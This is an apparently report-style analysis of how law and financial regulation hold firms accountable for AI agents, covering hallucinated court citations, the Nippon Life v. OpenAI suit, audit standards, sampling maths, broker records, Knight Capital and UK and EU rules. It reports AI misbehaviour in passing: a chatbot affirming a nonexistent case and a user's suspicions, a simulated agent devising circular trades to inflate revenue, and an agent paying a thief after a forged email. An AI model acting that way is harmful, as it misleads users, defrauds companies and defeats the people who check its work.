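Courts have applied this duty most visibly to citations that AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, had found 2,334 cases with hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. The figure counts cases, not sanctions. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. In October, about two-thirds of the cases were American, according to the vendor Vaquill. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases that month.

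Charlotin's count of court cases involving AI hallucinations is falling. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, and his list can include only errors that a court noticed. False descriptions of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, because someone has to read the decision rather than just search for the case.

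The penalties vary widely. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In August, a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

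### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Many people file without a lawyer, and they are less able to check what an AI system writes for them. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of such filings. A lawsuit in Chicago's federal court concerns whether the AI company can be liable for the results.

Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer, describes a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre in its complaint of 4 March 2026. She settled the claim in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. The complaint alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, so she fired her lawyers and had it draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge refused, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

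By Nippon Life's count, she also filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. In a second lawsuit, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One of these filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which doesn't exist. When someone acting for Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, the reply described the case as familiar and summarized it.

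Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, assisting an abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants a declaration that OpenAI broke the licensing law, $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that Dela Torre is responsible for her own filings, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argues that a program that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish described both sides' arguments on the motion.

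Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing it as a text predictor. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. OpenAI may find it harder to answer Nippon Life's reply that it is suing the company, not the program. A company can know things, and Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI monitored the chats. On the licensing claim, Kalish notes that Nippon Life sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit better.

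The fact that most helps OpenAI is that Dela Torre filed every paper herself. ChatGPT produced text, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and Rule 11 makes an unrepresented person responsible for what she signs. If an agent had submitted the papers through her account, the court would also have to ask which ones she had authorised.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to prove authorship without access to the chat records, which would be much better evidence than the similarities Nippon Life cites. It points to the papers' tone and layout, and to a scales-of-justice icon that appears in the same places in her filings and in ChatGPT's answers.

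### Signing what one cannot check

A common answer to these problems is to have a person sign at the end. This makes clear whose filing it is, and a lawyer who could lose her licence has good reason to read the filing before she signs. Signers have always relied on other people's work, as when a chief executive signs an annual report without checking every invoice behind it.

However, many signers vouch only for what they know. The photographer declares that her return is correct to the best of her knowledge and belief, so the less she can see of the agent's work, the less her declaration is worth and the harder it is to convict her. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial over false certifications to the SEC. He said that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil lawsuit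 later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Rule 11 is stricter because it requires an inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge held that the signer had broken the rule too, and ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty.

Even lawyers who know the risks of AI may not check its output. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the opposing side's brief. The next day, the lawyer who had filed it admitted that he hadn't checked the AI tool's citations, and he filed a corrected brief. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa adds that the lawyer led the AI subcommittee at his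 firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court didn't punish the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes another group of lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

A citation is one of the easiest things in a filing to check, because the signer can look it up, but an agent's data-gathering is harder. Suppose an agent draws on 400 invoices for a company's tax return and misreads four. A signer who checks 20 of them at random has about a 19% chance of finding any of the errors. This check also can't reveal an invoice that the agent never opened.

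To find what is missing, the signer needs a source that the agent didn't produce. The photographer could compare her return with her bank deposits, or with the IRS's record of what her customers reported paying her, though that record may be incomplete in April. The agent should also list every mailbox and account it failed to open, which would have led her to the missing $9,000.

The EU's transaction reporting rules require a similar comparison, even though nobody signs the reports. Firms must regularly check their trading desks' records against samples of the data the regulator received. This check can reveal a missing trade, which a signature on the report would not.

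## Company accounts and the external auditor

When an agent pays the wrong account, it usually also leaves a wrong entry in the books. After the parts distributor's agent sent $48,200 to a thief, the ledger showed the supplier as paid, although the distributor still owed the money. A lender reading those accounts would have underestimated the company's debt by $48,200.

Companies use internal controls to guard against errors in their accounts. An agent that posts entries or releases payments needs controls, such as a limit on each payment. An agent can also be a control, for example if it compares each invoice with the purchase order and blocks invoices that don't match. An auditor who relies on that check needs evidence that it works.

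### Listed and private companies

Since 1977, section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act has required companies that report to the SEC to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. These companies must also have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. "Reasonable" here means enough to satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. The SEC doesn't have to prove intent in a civil case, so a company could break the rule if its AI agent misposted entries for months and nobody noticed. One wrong entry in a sound system would probably not be a breach.

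In 2018, the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had together lost nearly $100 million to emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. It brought no cases against them, but warned that accounting controls must take such frauds into account. A listed company whose AI agent acted on a forged email would now find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseen.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and to publish its conclusion. An outside auditor must give an opinion too, except at companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million, many with revenue under $100 million, and most newly listed companies in their first five years. These limits may change, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, reported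 in September that it had commented on an SEC proposal about them (CAQ, 2026).

None of this applies to most private companies. If a bank or investor wants audited accounts from one, the auditor generally follows the standards of the Auditing Standards Board, part of the American accountants' professional body. Under those standards, the auditor does a full audit of internal control only if someone hires her to do one. In an ordinary audit, she still has to understand the controls well enough to see where the accounts could be wrong, but she can check many balances directly. If the distributor's auditor wrote to the supplier and asked how much the distributor owed, the reply would expose the missing $48,200.

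### What the auditor tests

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on internal control, *AS 2201*, directs the auditor to find out how transactions begin, who authorises them, and how the company processes and records them. She often does this with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the ledger. If she walks through one of the distributor's payments, she might miss the tool that edits suppliers' bank details unless she also asks where the account number came from.

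The standard ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they provide. Asking staff provides the least and is never enough on its own. Watching them work provides more, inspecting documents provides more still, and performing the control again provides the most. For an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders, this should mean that the auditor does the matching herself or with separate software. If she runs the agent again, it may repeat any mistake it made.

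Under AS 2201, an auditor can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error could get through undetected, the company has a material weakness and can't call its controls effective, even if no such error has happened. A listed company that let an agent redirect large payments without a call-back could therefore have a material weakness even if nobody had tried to defraud it.

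The evidence must also be reliable. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses a list produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. This applies to an agent's own list of the payments it made. A bank statement is more reliable because it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company.

The new paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information, such as a purchase order, that a company received from someone else and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. According to the PCAOB, the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies it will first cover the 2026 accounts.

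Audit firms found the rule hard to apply. CAQ (2025) asked for a year's delay because its members had unanswered questions and some doubted they could comply in time. The PCAOB kept the date but softened the rule in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). An auditor may skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable.

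That conclusion is harder to reach when an agent handles the documents. If the agent reads a supplier's PDF and stores only the fields it extracted, the auditor sees only the agent's version of the invoice, so the company should keep the original. Even then, applying paragraph .10A would not have exposed the forged email, because nobody at the distributor altered it. Auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must follow up signs of forgery.

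### Separation of duties

Companies try not to let one person approve a transaction, record it, handle the money and check the records afterwards. When these jobs are divided, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice an honest mistake. The distributor's agent changed the supplier's bank details and also made the payment, so the thief had to deceive only the agent.

A second agent can approve what the first one prepares, but if it runs on a copy of the same model and reads the same email, it may well fall for the same tricks. Suppose each agent misses 5% of forged emails. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of forgeries get past both. But if the second agent misses 80% of the forgeries that got past the first, 4% of all forgeries still get through, each with two approvals in the log.

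*CoffeeBench* (2026), by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG's Japanese audit firm, gives some evidence that a different model can be a better check. In its simulation, six AI agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell goods around a loop to make their revenue look higher. Whether the trades went ahead depended on which model ran the rival company, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. The simulation involved trading partners rather than an approval process inside one firm, but the refused trades failed because someone else had to agree, which is how separation of duties is supposed to work.

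Giving the second agent different information probably helps more than changing the model. An approver that sees only the bank details already on file, and has to get the supplier's answer by phone, isn't exposed to the forged email. The company must also monitor who can edit the agents' instructions, because an administrator with access to both sets can undo the separation alone.

Small companies often have too few staff to divide the work fully, and PCAOB rules let an auditor accept other controls if they are effective. At a firm with two people in accounts, the owner could personally confirm every change to a supplier's bank details.

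### Why one test case is enough for ordinary software

A conventional program handles the same input the same way every time, so an auditor can test it with very few cases. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, issued in 2004 and since replaced, gives the example of a system that pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and a record of delivery. The auditor tries to approve an invoice without a purchase order, then a duplicate, then one from an unknown supplier. The system rejects all three, and the auditor needs to try each kind only once.

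When a clerk does the same matching by hand, the auditor in the example picks 25 payments and redoes the matching, since the clerk's initials don't prove that he looked carefully.

Testing one case is enough for software only if nobody has changed the program. In the example, the auditor compares the dates on the program files with the installation date and tests the controls over changes. Under AS 2201, she may also rely on the result in later years without repeating the test, which auditors call benchmarking. According to the standard, benchmarking is especially suitable for purchased software that the customer can't alter.

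An agent fails both conditions. It may treat the same invoice differently on two runs, and a small difference in an invoice's wording can change what it does. The provider may also replace the model behind the agent, so the software can change even if the customer can't alter it.

### How many cases an agent needs

Suppose an agent gets each entry wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n entries in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

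n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

She rounds the answer up to a whole number, and she must find no errors at all in the sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct entries needed in a row | Wrong entries per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

For low error rates, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by p. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 cases if the plan allows no errors and 473 if it allows one. Finding 25 correct payments rules out only error rates above about 11%. Auditors accept 25 for a clerk's work partly because they have other evidence about the accounts. They could treat an agent the same way, but an agent may do the work of a whole department, so an undetected 5% error rate affects many more entries.

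The formula rests on assumptions that an agent can easily break:

- The sample is random. If the auditor picks only large or suspicious payments, AS 1105 doesn't let her project the result to the rest.
- Errors are independent and equally likely. One new invoice layout can produce 400 identical mistakes, and a random sample taken before the layout arrived would contain none of them. A thief also chooses his moment.
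- The auditor can recognise an error. She would count the distributor's $48,200 payment as correct if she compared it only with the supplier file.
- The agent stays the same throughout, including its model, instructions and tools.

Running one invoice 59 times doesn't satisfy the formula either, because it tests variation between runs but not between invoices.

A model update can change the error rate, so each version needs its own sample. If a company changes models four times a year and wants to rule out a 1% error rate for each version, it needs four samples of 299 entries, or 1,196 in total. A single sample of 299 spread evenly over the four versions would leave about 75 for each, enough to rule out only rates above about 4%.

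An auditor's opinion under section 404 is about controls at the end of the financial year, so a change of model late in the year can leave too little evidence. If the provider replaces the model on 15 December and the agent makes 20 payments each working day, the new model will have made about 240 by 31 December. That is too few to rule out a 1% error rate, even if every payment is right. The company could add evidence by running old invoices through the new model in a test system. This takes fairly little work because the auditor already knows the right answers, but it can't show how the model handles a kind of invoice that the company hasn't yet received.

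If an outside provider's service is part of the company's accounting system, the PCAOB standard also calls for evidence that the provider's relevant controls work, often a report by the provider's own auditor. A report that describes the controls without testing them isn't sufficient, and one that covers January to September provides no evidence about a model released in November.

A company can avoid much of this testing by putting ordinary software between the agent and the bank. If a fixed rule blocks every payment to a changed account until someone records a call-back, the auditor can test the rule with a few cases, however erratic the agent is. She still has to check that people actually make the calls they record.

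### What COSO, the audit firms and the PCAOB advise

Most American listed companies judge their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) explains how to apply the framework to generative AI, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. It advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need checking, and to control changes to prompts as they would changes to other important settings, with approvals and a version history.

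Its most useful idea for an auditor is its definition of reliance. A company relies on AI if the AI's output is part of its evidence that a financial control works. For example, a company relies on AI if a system matches entries to documents and a manager approves the entries after seeing only the system's results. The company must then keep a record of the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its test sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to support the control.

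COSO doesn't consider a company to be relying on the AI if a person redoes the match on all the items or on a sample. This seems too generous when the sample is small. If a person checks 20 of 10,000 items and finds no errors, that rules out only error rates above about 14%, and the company still depends on the AI for the other 9,980.

COSO gives the example of an agent that posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company samples entries afterwards. The threshold is easy to test because ordinary software can enforce it. Testing whether the model's high confidence scores really mean correct matches requires larger samples.

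COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. This has some precedent, since under AS 2201 a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates. But a company should set these ranges before it sees the results, or it could declare almost any error rate acceptable.

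COSO's guidance on generative AI isn't binding. KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations. EY reads it as recommending evidence of how AI shaped a decision during the work, as well as checks on the final result. Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner of Deloitte argue in *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice* that companies that act early can expand their use of generative AI with more confidence, especially in high-risk areas such as financial reporting.

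The PCAOB has said more about auditors' own use of AI than about agents in their clients' accounts departments. Its speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* focuses on how auditors can remain sceptical and accountable as AI tools begin to influence their judgement. Older standards still govern most uses of AI in audits, according to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, though the PCAOB asked in 2026 how it should update them. For now, auditors have to assess agents under rules written for clerks and conventional software.

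### How often agents get the books wrong

Researchers have mostly tested AI models on sets of accounting tasks, not on a working company's payments. In 2025, Penrose Labs tested whether models that are now well out of date could close a real business's books, using a year of its financial records. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the results suggested that popular models weren't suited to accurate accounting.

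Newer models still make many mistakes on hard tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, using grading criteria written by accountants. The best of the nine models, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% on average. Scores rose as the budget for each task increased from $1 to $50. Within a given budget, though, models did worse on the tasks where they spent more, presumably because those tasks were harder. High spending on an entry might therefore be a good reason to have a person check it.

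The most worrying result for an auditor comes from *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. No model got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. In a smaller set of tests, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, so an auditor tracing those entries would check the wrong records. Stronger instructions about citing hardly helped.

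Tumpati and colleagues also showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. This raised the share of exact balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became much worse at noticing that the source documents contradicted each other. A company that rewards an agent for making the books balance could similarly make it more likely to miss such contradictions. The six models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026.

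Software companies report higher scores. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), which has 101 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2%, a difference of two tasks. IT Brief UK reported that the best score in an earlier round was 77.3%. Digits claims 97.8% for its own accounting system. Both companies sell accounting software. DualEntry's test is also too small to establish the accuracy an auditor would want, since even a perfect score on 101 random tasks would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

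AI agents may do better as assistants to accountants. In a study described by Murray (2025), accountants who used generative AI closed the books faster and served more clients.

An experiment in *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) is also relevant to whether an agent should do the checking. The researchers planted faults in the tax filings and accounts of invented Brazilian companies and had AI agents look for them. The agents could run a conventional checking program whenever they liked, but in 38% to 42% of runs they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything. The program alone caught the faults it was built to find in 28 of 30 companies, while the better agent caught 58% of them. The comparison is unreliable because the agents could also read a file with hints about the faults, though this should have helped them.

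In later tests, the cheapest arrangement, counting both expected fines and time lost to false alarms, used an AI model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to fixed rules. But when delivery stamps carried a date format that the rules couldn't read, the rules missed all 15 of the faults involved, while an agent found them all. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory too, but the results support making fixed checks compulsory, because an agent that can choose whether to run a check may not run it.

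## Record-keeping and supervision rules for firms that deploy agents

Regulators require brokers, banks and insurers to keep records of their business and to supervise it. Both duties cover everything the firms' agents do, including actions nobody disputes. A firm can break either duty without harming a customer. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps and the firm had kept no copies.

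American rules specify a broker's records in unusual detail, so they are a good illustration of how record-keeping and supervision duties apply to software. For example, a brokerage might use an AI agent to read clients' emails and place the trades they ask for. A client could write to sell 500 shares, and the agent could sell 5,000 instead.

### What an American broker has to keep

SEC rules list the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 governs how the broker must store them and for how long. When a client orders a trade by email, the records include the email, the order ticket and the entry in the daily record of trades. The ticket must show the terms of the order, when the broker received and entered it, and the identity of any person who entered or accepted it for the client.

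Brokers that store records electronically used to need a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, explains that they may now choose a system that can recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. Brokers had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. This audit-trail alternative requires a time-stamped history containing:

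- every change to the record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did so
- any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to recreate the original

The third item fits agents badly. If the agent changes the order ticket from 500 shares to 5,000, no individual made the change, so the broker could argue that no name is required. The history would then show when the quantity changed but not what changed it. The fourth item arguably requires that missing information, since a record is hardly reliable if its author is unknown. A careful broker would record the agent's identifier and model version in any case.

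The audit trail also applies only to records that the rules require, not to drafts of them, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The law firm's example is the daily record of trades, which needs an audit trail, although each update during the day does not. By the same logic, a broker might not have to keep the first order that the agent drafted and discarded, even if the extra zero first appeared there. Brokers must also keep communications about their business, including internal memos, but it is unclear whether a message from one agent to another counts.

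A company that holds a broker's required records must file a written promise with the SEC to let examiners see the records and to hand over copies. A cloud company can file a lighter version only if the broker can access, copy and decrypt the records without its help. An agent's provider could therefore come under the rule if it holds the only copy of a required record. The broker can avoid depending on the provider by copying the agent's logs into its own system as they arrive.

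### Supervising software under a rule about people

The main supervision rule is Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. It requires each firm to have a system reasonably designed to keep it within the securities laws, with written procedures and named supervisors. A licensed supervisor must review the firm's transactions and leave written evidence of the review. She may concentrate on riskier trades, so she might never open a lower-risk trade of, say, 5,000 shares.

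FINRA's supervision rule directs firms to supervise "associated persons", meaning the people who work for them. An agent isn't one, but the firm is still responsible for the agent's trades and for the employees who set it up. Since January 2017, FINRA has also required people who design or significantly modify certain trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. An agent that generates orders could fit FINRA's definition of such an algorithm, in which case whoever designs its trading strategy might need to register.

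In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA (2025) described its rules as "technologically neutral" and devoted a page to AI agents. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority, and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data
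- where to require a person's involvement
- how to track an agent's actions and decisions
- how to limit what the agent can do

For generative AI in general, FINRA also mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These records would help the brokerage find out whether a model update caused the 5,000-share sale.

FINRA said explicitly that the report creates no new requirements, so a broker doesn't break a rule just by failing to keep prompt logs. But after a bad trade, an examiner will ask whether the firm's supervision was reasonable, and the firm will have trouble answering if it can't tell which version of the agent placed the order. FINRA had little experience with agents, since its members mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information.

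### Knight Capital and controls before an order

A supervisor who reviews trades at the end of the day can't stop an automated system that goes wrong in the morning. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC's order of October 2013 traced the loss to an ordinary software update:

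1. A technician copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.
2. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.
3. When the market opened, the old function kept sending orders, because it could no longer tell when it had filled a customer's order.
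4. From 212 customer orders, it produced about four million trades in 154 stocks.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which then began to do the same thing.

Knight's systems recorded the error and sent staff 97 emails about it before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts.

The SEC enforced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for the first time against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty. Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls that stop orders from reaching the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must manage the controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares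 piled up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could stop an order.

The parts distributor made much the same mistake with its call-back procedure, which its software didn't enforce. Both firms needed a fixed check that ran outside the faulty system.

The brokerage's controls would probably allow the sale of 5,000 shares, because an order of that size is not unusual. To catch it, the software would have to compare the order with the client's email or her holdings, or ask her to confirm.

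### American banks

US guidance on banks' model risk does not cover AI agents. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a quantitative model, such as a credit score, that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

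Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of some systems. If a bank's agent runs a credit-scoring model and then decides what to do with an application, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The agent may be the riskier part, because it chooses which data to feed into the model.

The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will criticise a bank only if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. A bank therefore can't use the exclusion as a defence if its agent pays the wrong people.

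The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the problems of agents for themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes regulators' silence to the speed of the technology and argues that banks should govern agents anyway. Both can be right, because banks have a duty to control their agents but they and their examiners have no agreed test of whether the controls are good enough. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

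### Britain's named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial services, has also declined to write rules for AI and relies mainly on three sets of existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers and to support their financial goals. Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business.

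Under that last regime, the FCA can penalise a senior manager if her firm breaks a rule in an area she is responsible for and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove that she failed to take such steps. Parliament had passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but replaced it in 2016 before it took effect. Even so, a manager with no record of what she did will find it hard to answer the FCA's evidence.

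One of the few penalties of this kind concerned a supplier's technology. In 2018, a failed move to a new computer system left many customers of the bank TSB unable to use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the FCA's sister regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly, including by checking whether the supplier was ready. A manager who buys an agent should probably keep a record of the questions she asked the provider, the test results she saw and her reasons for accepting them.

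In January 2026, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The resulting Mills Review, published in July, made seven recommendations, including monitoring the move to autonomous systems, adapting the regulatory framework to it and laying the foundations for "agentic finance". The Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime stay as they are, though within three to six months the FCA would review which activities need its authorisation, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

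Freshfields (2026) sees much of the Mills Review as preparation for a market in which customers delegate tasks to AI instead of getting help from it. A lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* argues that this shift makes it harder to answer the question "who is responsible?" That is only partly true for regulated firms, because the regime already requires them to name a manager for each important area. It is harder to show what that manager should have known about a system that can behave differently from one day to the next.

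#### The examples of October 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's help. They cover three areas, according to an analysis by Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026):

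- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
- governance and accountability
- operational resilience

Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some lawyers expect penalties and warn that the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). If both views are right, firms could face penalties under standards they still find unclear.

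#### The statement of 24 November

A month later, the FCA addressed agents directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the agent or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

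Firms must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. They should work out how to recognise these agents, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liability they would take on by doing so. Several large American banks addressed similar questions this autumn with terms that place the risk on the customer, but the Consumer Duty makes it harder for a British bank to rely on such terms alone.

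According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's advice to consumers describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, also reported that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits. A bank that lets agents pay within preset limits needs a record of the limits as well as the payments.

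Technology companies may need authorisation themselves. An app that only displays a customer's balances might later gain the ability to move her money or arrange a loan, which would be regulated business. Albu reports that the company wouldn't be exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider. Authorisation would also bring the company under the FCA's record-keeping rules, which matters in disputes because the provider often holds the only log of what the customer told the agent to do.

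The FCA also plans to use agents. Under the Mills Review's proposal, the FCA's AI systems would help supervise firms. In *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, Deloitte expects this to let the regulator analyse firms' data faster and more systematically. A firm that keeps its agents' records as scattered screenshots and free text would struggle under such supervision.

### The EU's logging rules

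The EU's AI Act is the main law that expressly requires logs from AI systems, but it does so only for uses that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
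- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Most of the agents in this report's examples would fall outside these rules. The high-risk list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, deciding who receives essential public benefits, and hiring. It doesn't include paying invoices, preparing tax returns, keeping company accounts or handling water damage claims. A system like Robodebt that reclaimed welfare payments would be on the list if it met the act's definition of AI. Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, unless they profile people.

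The act's division between provider and deployer can also leave a gap in record-keeping. If a bank turns a general-purpose model into a credit-assessment agent, it may become the provider of the high-risk system as well as its deployer. Articles 19 and 26 then both apply to the bank, but each covers only logs under the bank's control. Logs that stay with the model's developer may fall outside both articles, so the bank should secure access to them by contract.

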